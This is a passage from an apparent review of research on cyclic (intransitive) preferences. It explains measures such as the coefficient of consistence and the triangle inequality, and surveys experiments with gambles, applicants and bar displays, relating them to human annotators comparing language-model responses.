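The simplest way to measure inconsistency is to count cyclic triples. Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistence, for a judge who has compared every pair among n items once:

ζ = 1 − d / d_max

Here d is the number of cyclic triples and d_max is the largest number possible, which is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. A value of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortcut for d. The value of d is the total number of triples minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items, where w is the number of comparisons an item won.

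Suppose an annotator compares every pair of five responses, and the choices fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E except that E beats A. The responses then have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. There are ten triples, and the amounts to subtract are 3, 3, 1, 0 and 0, which leaves three cycles. The maximum for five responses is five, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If the annotator instead departs from the ranking only by picking B over A, the wins are 3, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The amounts to subtract add up to ten, so there are no cycles and ζ = 1.

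In both cases a single choice is out of place, but the coefficient is 0.4 in one and 1 in the other. Regenwetter and colleagues give a more extreme example with 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, where the person prefers the higher number in every pair but one. There is one cycle if the exception is preferring 0 to 2, and there are 100 if it is preferring 0 to 101.

The coefficient also depends on how many responses the annotator compares. Someone who chooses by flipping coins will average 0.75 with three responses, 0.5 with five and 0.25 with ten, because the largest possible share of cyclic triples falls from 100% with three responses toward 25% as the number grows. The annotator with one choice out of place scores 0.4, which is below the coin-flipping average for five responses. Allowing ties also changes the scale. According to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with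 and without ties* (2017), at most two of the four triples among four items can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be with ties.

Even on a fixed scale, a count from one round of comparisons doesn't show whether a cycle is stable or accidental. Pokharel and colleagues describe two imaginary judges. One draws a new random ranking for each round and answers every comparison from it, so the coefficient is perfect each time even though the rankings are unrelated. The other gives the same cyclic answers in every round and gets a low coefficient. A developer looking for systematic cycles is concerned only with the second judge, and would need repeated rounds to detect the problem.

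Regenwetter and colleagues use coins to explain the statistical side. If someone flips ten coins 20 times each, all ten may land heads slightly more or less than ten times, which is no reason to think they are unfair. But if one coin lands heads all 20 times, that is strong evidence of bias. Counting the coins that didn't land heads exactly ten times would make the first result look ten times worse than the second. Similarly, many triples with choices near 50–50 can produce a lot of cycles but very little evidence of intransitivity. This is why Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, object to classifying people as intransitive by a numerical index that no model of choice supports.

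### Tests based on choice rates

Researchers who have many choices from one person on each pair can test specific explanations instead. Write P(xy) for the probability that the person chooses x over y. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(xy) ≥ 1/2 and P(yz) ≥ 1/2, then P(xz) ≥ 1/2

Tversky's definition of preference implies this rule, and a violation means that the annotator's majority choices form a cycle. An annotator with one fixed ranking and error rates below 50 percent always satisfies the rule. A violation too large to be a chance result of near-ties therefore rules out a single ranking with random error, but changing standards could still explain it, as the case of Jim's advisor shows.

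The triangle inequality is a test for changing standards. It requires that, for any three options in any order,

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose a person has a consistent ranking at every moment. They rank y above x in a share 1 − P(xy) of moments, and z above y in a share 1 − P(yz). In the remaining moments, which make up at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1 of the total, they rank x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. So P(xz) must be at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, which rearranges to the inequality. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, the converse also holds for up to five options, so if the choice rates satisfy every triangle inequality, some mixture of rankings can reproduce them exactly.

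The example includes another student, Bob, whose advisor chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent. The two advisors get opposite results.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's advisor | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Violated | Satisfied: the sum is exactly 1 |
| Bob's advisor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Satisfied | Violated: the sum is 1.1 |

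Bob's advisor looks more reasonable, since his majority choices in all three pairs fit the ranking A, B, C. But if he always chose the nearest place, he would have to choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that he is the only one of the two advisors whose rationality is in doubt.

That conclusion assumes he never makes a mistake. Birnbaum considers a person with one fixed ranking who errs on 10 percent of choices between X and Y, 10 percent between Y and Z, and 30 percent between X and Z. This person's choice rates would be exactly those of Bob's advisor. With long responses, errors could be most common on X and Z even though they are farthest apart in the ranking, because two responses that differ in many ways can be harder to compare than two that differ in one.

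Passing the test also proves less than it seems to. Birnbaum constructs two hypothetical people who each make all three comparisons in 100 separate rounds.

| Choices in a round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Overall: A over B** | 66% | 66% |
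| **Overall: B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Overall: C over A** | 67% | 66% |

Person 1 never produces a cycle and Person 2 always does, yet their choice rates are almost identical and both satisfy the triangle inequality. A person can pass both tests while having cyclic preferences most of the time. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, describes a mixture of one-third each cycle and one-third the ranking X, Y, Z. The choice rates are then two-thirds for X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z, which could also come from a person who always ranks them X, Y, Z but sometimes makes mistakes.

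### Estimating errors from repeated choices

Birnbaum instead keeps the three choices from each round together and measures error separately. His true-and-error model assumes that a person has one set of true preferences, cyclic or not, during a short session, and that independent errors affect the responses. True preferences may change between sessions.

The researcher presents each pair twice within a session, among other tasks. If the true preference hasn't changed, the two answers differ only when the person makes an error on one occasion and not on the other, so

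reversal rate = 2e(1 − e)

A person who reverses 18 percent of their choices within a session has an error rate of 10 percent. This estimate doesn't assume that the preferences are transitive or that every pair has the same error rate. For annotators, the 68 percent agreement after three days mentioned in the first section would correspond roughly to an error rate of 20 percent, which would produce cycles in 16 percent of triples. But some of those reversals may have been real changes of mind.

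Repeating the comparisons also makes accidental cycles much easier to recognize. The table gives the chance of observing A over B, B over C, and C over A if the error rate is 10 percent on every pair.

| True preferences | In one round | In both of two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| This cycle | 72.9% | 53.1% |

A person whose preferences truly form the cycle is nine times as likely to produce it once as a person who has the ranking, and 81 times as likely to produce it twice.

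Two rounds of three choices have 64 possible outcomes. The model uses three error rates and the shares of the eight possible sets of true preferences to predict how often each outcome should occur. The researcher finds the values that fit best, then fits the model again with the shares of both cycles set to zero. If the fit becomes significantly worse, errors and changes between rankings cannot account for the data.

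Birnbaum's 2020 reanalysis applied the model to a group of 100 people who had each judged the same triples twice. A group analysis can estimate how common cyclic preferences are, but it can't show whether a few people have them all the time or many have them occasionally. To tell these cases apart, Birnbaum had 22 people make each choice twice in each of 30 sessions and fitted the model to each person separately.

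### The dispute over independence

Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter's group that a circular majority does not prove that a person has cyclic preferences. They disagree about whether choice rates are enough to determine if a person's preferences are cyclic, and about what researchers may assume when they test those rates.

Regenwetter and colleagues test whether a violation of the triangle inequality is larger than chance would produce. Their test treats a person's repeated choices on a pair as independent draws with a fixed probability, and they tried to make this realistic by placing other gambles between repetitions. Birnbaum reanalyzed their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 participants, rounds close together in time resembled each other more than rounds far apart. This would happen by chance about 4 times in 1,000 if each person were equally likely to show the pattern or its opposite.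 It suggests that people's preferences drift during an experiment rather than changing at random from one choice to the next.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the original analysis in *Reply*. They applied an established test of independence, which counts how often a person's choice changes from one presentation of a pair to the next. The test rejected independence in about 3 percent of 540 cases, no more than false alarms would explain. But it examines each pair separately, with 20 choices per pair, so it could miss a slow drift that is visible only across all the pairs. The researchers also criticized two tests that Birnbaum had since developed, because no participant failed either test on all three sets of gambles and because the tests' false-alarm rates were unknown. In their own simulations, however, those rates were about 4 to 6 percent, close to the intended 5 percent.

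Cha and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality doesn't require independence, although the statistical test does. If a consistent person's mixture of rankings changes during the study, their underlying average choice rates still satisfy every triangle inequality, but the test's significance level can be wrong.

They also object that the true-and-error model has to assume that preferences can change between rounds of choices but not within them. The researcher decides which choices belong to the same round, and the participant doesn't know where the boundaries are. In the gamble experiment, the second round began for some pairs before the first had finished for others. Cha and colleagues show that without a restriction on when preferences can change, a model that lets them change can fit any data.

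Birnbaum's later design largely meets this objection, because sessions are separated in time rather than grouped by the researcher afterwards. It also produced further evidence of drift, since 21 of the 22 participants had more reversals between sessions that were farther apart. The assumption that preferences stay constant within a session is still an approximation, but researchers can check it using the 64 possible outcomes. Choice rates cannot distinguish Person 1 from Person 2, however many choices the researcher collects. Birnbaum's argument for keeping each round together is therefore more persuasive when the question is whether one annotator's preferences are cyclic.

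Memory is a more serious problem for his method with long responses than with gambles. Two gambles that differ by a few cents and a few percentage points are easy to forget, but an annotator may well recognize two 300-word answers an hour after reading them and repeat the earlier verdict from memory. If that verdict was a mistake, repeating it would make it look like a settled preference. The estimated error rate would then be too low, and an accidental cycle could appear twice and be mistaken for a systematic one. Waiting longer between the two readings reduces this risk but gives the annotator's standards more time to change.

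## Experiments with gambles: do individuals have cyclic preferences?

Most of the evidence on cycles within one person comes from choices between simple gambles, which offer some chance of winning a prize and otherwise pay nothing. Researchers can set a gamble's two attributes, the probability and the prize, exactly, and they can ask for the same choice many times. Even so, psychologists have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether these choices show cyclic preferences.

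### Tversky's experiment

Earlier experiments had found no significant cycles in people's preferences, and Tversky wanted to know whether a researcher could produce them reliably. He designed five gambles to produce cycles in people who ignore small differences in probability. He did not try to measure how common cycles are.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
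| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that showed the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. This made prizes easier to compare than probabilities. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbors in the table, and the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

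He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates on the four neighboring pairs and on A against E, three times each. For the main experiment, he kept only the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the neighboring pairs but preferred E to A. They came once a week for five weeks and judged all ten pairs four times per session, so each person made 20 choices per pair. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember. After each session, participants played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

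The first participant chose the larger prize 81 percent of the time between neighboring gambles, 65 percent between gambles two steps apart, 43 percent at three steps, and 15 percent between A and E. This person's majority choices included A over C, C over E, and E over A. The majority choices of six of the eight participants formed cycles, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. By his test, five of the six significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that majority choices must not form a cycle.

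The participants had not noticed that their preferences were intransitive. One of them explained that he took the higher prize when the probabilities were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When the experimenter asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." After hearing what transitivity meant, the participants were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

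The cycles depended heavily on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other, unscreened students a short test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met his screening criterion with the original set, six with a set that doubled the steps in probability, and eight with a set that used smaller prizes, 10 cents apart instead of 25.

### The reanalyses

The first objection was to Tversky's statistics. When a person's observed choice rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, the closest rates that satisfy it lie at the edge of what the rule allows, where his method for calculating significance is not valid. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) corrected the calculation, which according to Regenwetter and colleagues left one significant violation out of five. Ranyard and colleagues later applied a more accurate test and found three, a result they say supersedes the earlier one.

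Another objection was that a circular majority can come from changing standards. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality, which must hold if a person only switches between consistent rankings. Tversky's first participant chose A over C in 14 of 20 choices and C over E in 12 of 20. Switching between rankings would then require at least 6 choices of A over E, but this person made only 3. That violates the inequality, but a test of all ten pairs together gave a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily explain violations of this size.

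Six of the eight participants violated at least one triangle inequality. The violation was clearly significant for one (p = 0.01) and borderline for another (p = 0.05). Because Tversky had selected all eight for their apparent cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that even the clear case might be a false positive.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without screening anyone. One set of gambles was Tversky's, with prizes raised to $22.40–$28.00 to match 2007 prices. In a second set, every gamble had average winnings of $8.80, which should make the trade-offs harder. In the third, the prizes were gift certificates of equal value for things like sandwiches, movie rentals and paperback books. Each participant judged every pair 20 times.

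| Gambles | Participants who violated a triangle inequality | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal average winnings | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Gift certificates | 6 of 18 | 0 |

The same person produced both significant violations. With 54 tests at the 5 percent level, two or three false positives would be unsurprising, so the researchers concluded that the data gave little reason to doubt transitivity.

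A null result like this means little if the test would have missed real cycles. To check, Regenwetter and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 sets of choice rates that no mixture of rankings can produce, and simulated a participant for each. The test detected the violation in 76.6 percent of the simulated participants. None of them satisfied every triangle inequality, whereas 14 of the 18 real participants did with Tversky's gambles.

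That power estimate assumes that a person who violates the model is equally likely to have any of the choice rates the model excludes. Many of those rates are far from any that a consistent person could produce, but the rates of someone with a real cycle may be close to the model's boundary or inside it. Suppose a person truly prefers A to C, C to E, and E to A, and errs on 30 percent of choices. They then make each of these three choices 70 percent of the time, so the rates add up to 2.1, just over the limit of 2. A test with 20 choices per pair would rarely detect so small an excess. If the person erred on more than a third of choices, they would satisfy the inequality even though their cycle was stable. The replication is therefore good evidence against strong, reliable cycles in most people, but much weaker evidence against mild ones.

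Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the same data and penalize a model that could have fit almost anything. They compared each transitivity rule with an unconstrained model that allows any choice rates. Ranyard and colleagues report that this gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants, and against the triangle inequality for three. In four replications of his experiment, such analyses gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20 percent of participants and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. "Strong" here means that the unconstrained model predicted the data at least about three times as well, a fairly low bar. In significance tests on Tversky's study and two replications, the triangle inequality fit poorly for only 9 percent of participants.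 Across these analyses, people differed, and most participants' choices were compatible with a mixture of rankings.

### Large samples

Researchers cannot estimate how many people have cyclic preferences from a few dozen participants, especially if they selected some participants for apparent cycles. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested hundreds of people on Tversky's gambles. Each person judged every pair twice, which let the researchers apply a true-and-error model.

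In the first experiment, the probabilities appeared as numbers. Of 417 students, 5 repeated the predicted cycle of A over C, C over E, and E over A, and 5 repeated the opposite cycle. When the prizes were a hundred times larger, 1 of 327 students repeated the predicted cycle and 1 repeated the opposite. By far the most common pattern was to rank the gambles by probability, with E first. After allowing for errors, the researchers estimated that about 5 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second truly had cyclic preferences, counting both directions.

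Counting cycles among A, C and E misses some people, however. Someone who ignores a one-step difference in probability but not a two-step difference would prefer C to A, E to C, and E to A, which is an ordinary ranking. Their cycle would appear only in triples that include neighbors, such as A, B and C. But checking the neighboring pairs didn't turn up many more cycles. Only 18 people in the first group and 29 in the second consistently chose the larger prize between neighbors, and only 5 of those 18 and 10 of those 29 preferred E to A.

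Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected that Tversky had found more cycles because he used discs, so they ran a second experiment with pie charts. Some participants saw only the charts, while others also saw the probabilities as numbers. Among the 361 people who saw only charts, 11 repeated the predicted cycle, and the estimated share with cyclic preferences was about 6 percent. A model without cycles fit these data significantly worse. Among participants who also saw numbers, the estimate was between 1 and 2 percent.

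The share of people counted as cyclic depends as much on the criterion as on the display. Tversky's screening criterion, which doesn't separate errors from true preferences, would count 17 percent of the students who saw only charts as cyclic, and 27 percent of the people recruited online for the same task. The second figure is not far below the 36 percent in Tversky's unscreened group. Therefore, much of the apparent disagreement about how common cycles are comes from whether researchers count everyone whose choices look cyclic or only those whose cycles remain after correcting for error.

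Birnbaum and Gutierrez also questioned whether people with apparent cycles were comparing attribute by attribute. They offered a choice between a risky gamble that pays $7.25 or $1.25 and a safer one that pays $4.25 or $3.25. Both gambles had the same chance of paying their larger amount, which was 5 percent in one version and 95 percent in the other. A person who only adds up the differences between attributes should ignore this probability, because it is the same for both gambles, and should choose the same way in both versions. Instead, 190 of 321 students chose the safer gamble at 5 percent and the risky one at 95 percent, both times they were asked. So did 26 of the 37 who met Tversky's screening criterion.

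The researchers propose that these people evaluate each gamble as a whole, but sometimes can't tell two similar slices of a pie chart apart and so treat them as equal. This would still produce a cycle, but because of limited perception rather than a rule for weighing attributes. Clearer information would then remove most of the cycles, as adding numbers did here.

Birnbaum later looked for cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a threshold rule that ignores differences in probability smaller than 10 percentage points. In the study, 266 students chose between pairs of three gambles: a 70 percent chance of $100, a 78 percent chance of $50, and an 85 percent chance of $25. The heuristic predicts that they will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The students went through two nearly identical series of choices. In one, 18 showed this cycle,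 and in the other, 9 did, but nobody showed it in both. More than half ranked the gambles by prize both times.

This result counts strongly against the heuristic but less against cycles in general. The first gamble pays $70 on average and the third about $21, so anyone who gives some weight to every difference has good reason to prefer the first. Tversky's gambles were much closer in value. A single round of choices can also be misleading. In another of Birnbaum's tests, 17 percent of 242 students made the three choices that form the predicted cycle, yet a model with only consistent rankings and random errors fit the data well.

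### Evidence from response times

The tests so far use only people's choices. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also uses how long each choice took. Its method relies on the well-established findings that people make fewer errors and decide faster when one option seems much better than the other.

Choice rates alone can mislead because they don't show how strong a preference is. A person who picks x over y 60 percent of the time may prefer x only slightly on those occasions but prefer y strongly on the rest, and so prefer y on average. Response times can reveal this, because the strong preferences for y should produce fast choices.

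In the model, a person has an average strength of preference for x over y, which is negative if they prefer y. On each occasion, noise that averages zero raises or lowers this strength. The person chooses x if the result is positive and y if it is negative, and chooses faster the farther the result is from zero. The method concludes that the person prefers x if, for every time limit t,

P(chooses x within time t) ≥ P(chooses y within time t)

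A choice is made within a given time when the momentary strength exceeds some level m in either direction. The condition therefore means that, for every m, a strength above m in favor of x is at least as likely as one above m in favor of y. Every leaning toward y is thus offset by one at least as strong toward x, so the average strength cannot favor y. This holds even if the noise is asymmetric or differs between pairs.

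If the condition holds for x over y and y over z, and holds strictly for z over x, then the average preferences form a cycle. Under the model's assumptions, transitive preferences with noise cannot produce such data. One participant chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 in 65 percent of choices, and chose the $425 gamble over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 90 percent. But the same person chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60 percent of choices. The response times satisfied the condition for all three pairs. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's, because the person usually chose the better chance when the gambles were close and the larger prize when they were farther apart.

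Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that their method also rules out changing standards. In the previous section's example, the advisor picks whichever meeting place is closest to her classroom. She chooses the library over the alumni center on only one of the three days, when the library is nearest and the alumni center is farthest. Her unusual choices are therefore her easiest, and if easy choices are fast, the condition fails and the method reports no cycle. But if she took equally long over every choice, the method would report a cycle, even though she has a consistent ranking each day. Their argument therefore depends on response times reflecting how large the difference seems to the person.

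The researchers applied the method to two existing datasets. In the first, from Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people each made 960 choices, covering 20 pairs of gambles in four conditions with different displays and time limits. In the second, from Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people judged each of ten pairs 20 times while in a brain scanner. The table gives averages across participants. A loop is a sequence of three or more gambles that returns to its start.

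| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loops with cyclic majority choices | 21% | 15% |
| Loops where the method could determine every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that were cyclic | 19% | 14% |

The share of cycles barely changed when the researchers kept only loops with clear preferences. It should have dropped sharply if errors had caused most of the cyclic majorities. The results also didn't differ significantly between the first and second halves of sessions, as they might have if tiredness or inattention had caused the cycles.

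These percentages are shares of loops, not of people. In the second dataset, at least half of the participants had one or more cycles, but each person had many loops in which one could appear. The theorem also applies to a person's true choice rates and response times, which the researchers had to estimate from limited data. The 60 percent in the example is 12 choices out of 20, and someone flipping a coin would pick that gamble at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. The response-time condition makes an accidental cycle less likely, but some reported cycles may still be accidents. The method gives good reason to think that errors don't explain all cyclic choices, but it doesn't establish how many people have stable cycles.

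### Fitting models that allow cycles

Instead of asking whether choices violate transitivity, Ranyard and colleagues asked which process describes them best. They simplified Tversky's additive difference model, in which a person weighs the gap on one attribute against the gap on the other. Tversky's gambles are evenly spaced, so a single number d, the number of steps between two gambles, describes both gaps. The strength of preference for the larger prize is then

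strength = a₀ + a₁d

and the logistic function turns this into a probability. If the line crosses zero between one step and four, the person prefers the larger prize at some distances and the better chance at others, which produces a cycle. For Tversky's first participant, the best fit is 2.52 − 0.98d, which crosses zero at about 2.6 steps.

| Steps apart | Chose the larger prize | Model |
|---|---|---|
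| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

Two numbers describe all ten choice rates closely. The rival model, a version of the threshold rule, replaces the line with a sudden switch.

A cyclic version of the straight-line model fit six of Tversky's eight participants, but for four of those six, at least one of the transitivity rules also fit acceptably. Bayes factors distinguished the models better and favored a cyclic model for all six. The evidence against both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality was strong for three of them, but a mixture of rankings remained plausible for the other three.

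Ranyard and colleagues then added four replications, for a total of about 90 people, and tested whether cycles were predictable. For most of the studies, they could use a pretest or a separate set of choices to identify people likely to have cycles, much as Tversky had done. In two-thirds of the people identified this way, a cyclic model fit best and had strong Bayesian support. Accidental cycles would not carry over from one set of choices to another, so this result is some of the best evidence that a few people have a stable way of choosing that leads to cycles.

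For about 20 percent of all participants, the straight-line model with some violation of transitivity fit significantly better than the threshold model and had stronger Bayesian support. These participants' choices shifted gradually with distance, as if they were weighing both attributes throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles come only from differences too small to see. But these models add up attribute differences, so they cannot explain why a probability shared by both gambles changed so many choices in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiment.

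### What the two sides agree on

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret individual cases, but both sides find that cycles are the exception. Birnbaum and Gutierrez, who defend transitive theories, rejected the hypothesis that nobody has cyclic preferences, at least when people see only pie charts. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who argue for cyclic preferences, found that more than four-fifths of the loops they could fully determine were consistent with a ranking. Estimates of the share of people with cyclic preferences range from about 1 percent, when probabilities are shown as numbers and the analysis corrects for errors, to roughly a quarter, when Tversky's gambles are used with the more lenient Bayesian standard.

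All of these estimates come from gambles that researchers chose because a theory predicted cycles, so they probably overstate how often cycles would occur among arbitrary options. Tversky's gambles have similar average winnings, and each step trades a little more probability for a little less money. When he changed the size of those steps, the number of people who met his criterion fell by a third or more. Birnbaum and Gutierrez used his gambles with a different display and could not reproduce his rate. Nobody selects a language model's responses to differ by such controlled amounts, so three responses would have the right combination of small and large differences only by chance.

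## When choices among richer options become more or less cyclic

A gamble with one prize and one probability is much simpler than a 300-word answer. Experiments in which people chose among college applicants, consumer products or sequences of numbers come somewhat closer to an annotator's task. Several also changed one condition at a time, which helps identify what makes cycles more or less common.

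### College applicants with three attributes

In Tversky's second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between hypothetical college applicants. A chart showed each applicant's percentile rank on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told the students that ability would matter most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. A threshold rule makes sense under those conditions, so the instructions may have encouraged some students to use one.

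Tversky selected his participants, as he had for the gambles. In a first session, the students judged all 45 pairs of ten applicants once. From each applicant to the next, ability rose by 3 points while stability fell by 6 and social facility by 10. Tversky kept students who chose the less able applicant in at least six of the nine neighboring pairs but the more able one in at least seven of the ten pairs that were farthest apart. Fifteen of the 36 students qualified, but some of them may not have had cyclic preferences. A student who was indifferent between neighbors and firmly preferred the more able applicant in the farthest pairs would qualify by chance about a quarter of the time.

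Tversky then estimated how large a gap in ability had to be before it decided each student's choice, and designed new applicants around that gap. Students with an estimated threshold of 12 points saw these five:

| Applicant | Ability | Stability | Social facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 90 | 85 |
| B | 72 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 78 | 70 | 55 |
| D | 84 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 90 | 50 | 25 |

About two weeks after the first session, the students judged all ten pairs of their new applicants three times. Their majority choices were circular in 30.7 percent of triples. Tversky calculated that 19.9 percent would be circular if each student had a consistent ranking but made errors, and 30.2 percent if they followed the threshold rule. The observed share exceeded the consistent-ranking figure for 14 of the 15 students.

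Changing standards are unlikely to explain the difference. The applicants are evenly spaced on every attribute, so if students took the percentiles at face value, any fixed weights would rank them either from A to E or from E to A. A student whose weights varied would only switch between these two opposite rankings, which could produce a circular majority only by chance. Tversky's result is good evidence of systematic cycles in the selected group, but three repetitions per pair were too few to test each student properly, so it does not show which students had them.

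None of the students had noticed their cycles, and a few emphatically denied having any. After hearing the threshold rule explained, one of them called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

It's less clear whether a third attribute made cycles more likely. In pilot studies with two-attribute applicants, a much smaller share of students met the selection criterion. But those students took part in groups rather than individually, so the number of attributes may not explain the difference.

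May had already argued that preferences based on many criteria should sometimes be circular, and he reported observing such preferences. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) cites his evidence as an early demonstration of systematic intransitivity, but Tversky lists it among seven experiments that found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Since circular choices can also come from error, May's observations are weaker evidence than Tversky's.

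### Small changes to the options

Tversky had to fit the applicants to each student because cycles depend on the sizes of the gaps. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, show how sensitive they can be. They designed eleven triples of gambles to produce cycles, and participants judged every pair in two separate rounds. Each gamble paid one of three equally likely amounts. Two of the triples were almost the same:

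| | First triple | Second triple |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | £15, £15 or £3 | £15, £15 or £6 |
| Gamble Y | £10 for certain | £11 for certain |
| Gamble Z | £27, £5 or £5 | £28, £6 or £6 |
| **Participants with a cycle, round 1** | 59% | 23% |
| **Participants with a cycle, round 2** | 60% | 21% |
| **Same cycle in both rounds** | 26% | 9% |

Changing the prizes by no more than £3 cut the rate by more than half. Across the other nine triples, the rate ranged from 4 to 35 percent.

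Random error or changing standards alone made at most a third of triples cyclic in the earlier examples, which is too few to explain the 59 percent. Some participants must have compared the gambles in a way that leads to cycles. But only 26 percent showed the same cycle twice, so a single round greatly overstates how many had a stable one. The rate for any one triple is also a poor guide to how often the same people would have cycles among other options.

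### Grouping information by attribute or by option

More recent experiments support Tversky's prediction that the layout of information affects how people compare options. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes* (2023) reports that students violated transitivity more often when the display grouped information by attribute than when it grouped the same information by option.

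*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026), which appears to cover the same research, describes three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication. Each choice appeared on a single screen, so participants didn't have to remember earlier screens. The researchers used statistical methods that Regenwetter's group recommends, which makes random error a less likely explanation. Participants were much more likely to have transitive preferences when the layout helped them combine the information about each option. They also differed greatly, so layout alone doesn't determine whether a particular person's preferences are cyclic.

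This is the most direct evidence that a designer can reduce cycles without changing the options, but the displays were much simpler than a pair of long responses.

### Discounting the weaker value

Comparing options attribute by attribute can lead to cycles, but Tversky argued that people do it because it saves effort. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argue in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that it can also make choices more accurate.

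In their first experiment, 28 people saw nine pairs of bars, one pair every 400 milliseconds, and said whether the left or right bars were taller on average. In some trials, the two averages were equal but one side had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. Participants chose that side 61 to 63 percent of the time. The researchers arranged these sequences in triples, so that sequence A had the taller bar more often than B, B more often than C, and C more often than A.

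Simply counting wins would produce this pattern, but it would not explain another result, that participants also favored the side whose heights varied more. The researchers propose selective integration, in which a person adds up the values on each side but gives less weight to the lower value in each pair. The three responses used earlier to illustrate counting attributes show how this leads to a cycle. Response A scores 9, 6 and 3 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, B scores 3, 9 and 6, and C scores 6, 3 and 9. All three total 18. Suppose an annotator halves the lower score on each attribute:

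| Comparison | First response | Second response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 + 3 + 1.5 = 13.5 | 1.5 + 9 + 6 = 16.5 | B |
| B and C | 1.5 + 9 + 3 = 13.5 | 6 + 1.5 + 9 = 16.5 | C |
| C and A | 3 + 1.5 + 9 = 13.5 | 9 + 6 + 1.5 = 16.5 | A |

The same response is worth 13.5 in one comparison and 16.5 in another, because its value depends on its rival.

Tsetsos and colleagues tested for cycles within individuals by having 21 people judge job candidates from bars showing each candidate's intelligence, motivation and experience. Each person saw the same three candidates many times. Eleven of the 21 significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, and three significantly violated the triangle inequality.

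Changing standards could explain the people who violated only the first rule. But participants chose correctly on 85 to 98 percent of ordinary trials, which suggests they used more than one attribute. As with the gambles, the triangle inequality can miss noisy cycles. In the first experiment, for example, the average choice rates around the cycle add to 1.86, below the limit of 2. The true number of people with systematic cycles may therefore lie between three and eleven.

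Hurry does not seem to be the main cause. The preference for the side with more wins persisted when the researchers slowed the bars to one pair per second, and it was stronger with twelve pairs than with six.

Whether discounting lower values improves accuracy depends on where noise arises. If a person only misperceives individual bars, giving every bar equal weight is most accurate. But if noise also affects the running totals, discounting the lower value in each pair can help. The better option usually wins more pairs, so discounting widens the gap between the totals and makes later noise less likely to reverse it. Sometimes the worse option wins more pairs, and discounting causes a mistake. In the researchers' simulations, discounting still improved accuracy overall when the totals were noisy enough.

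In four experiments, people whose choices suggested more noise in the totals also discounted lower values more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. This gives the argument some indirect support. But the gain in accuracy comes from simulations, which assume that people cannot overcome the noise by amplifying both values equally. Even if the argument is right, it explains cycles only as a possible side effect of a useful habit.

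### When the correct answer is a sum

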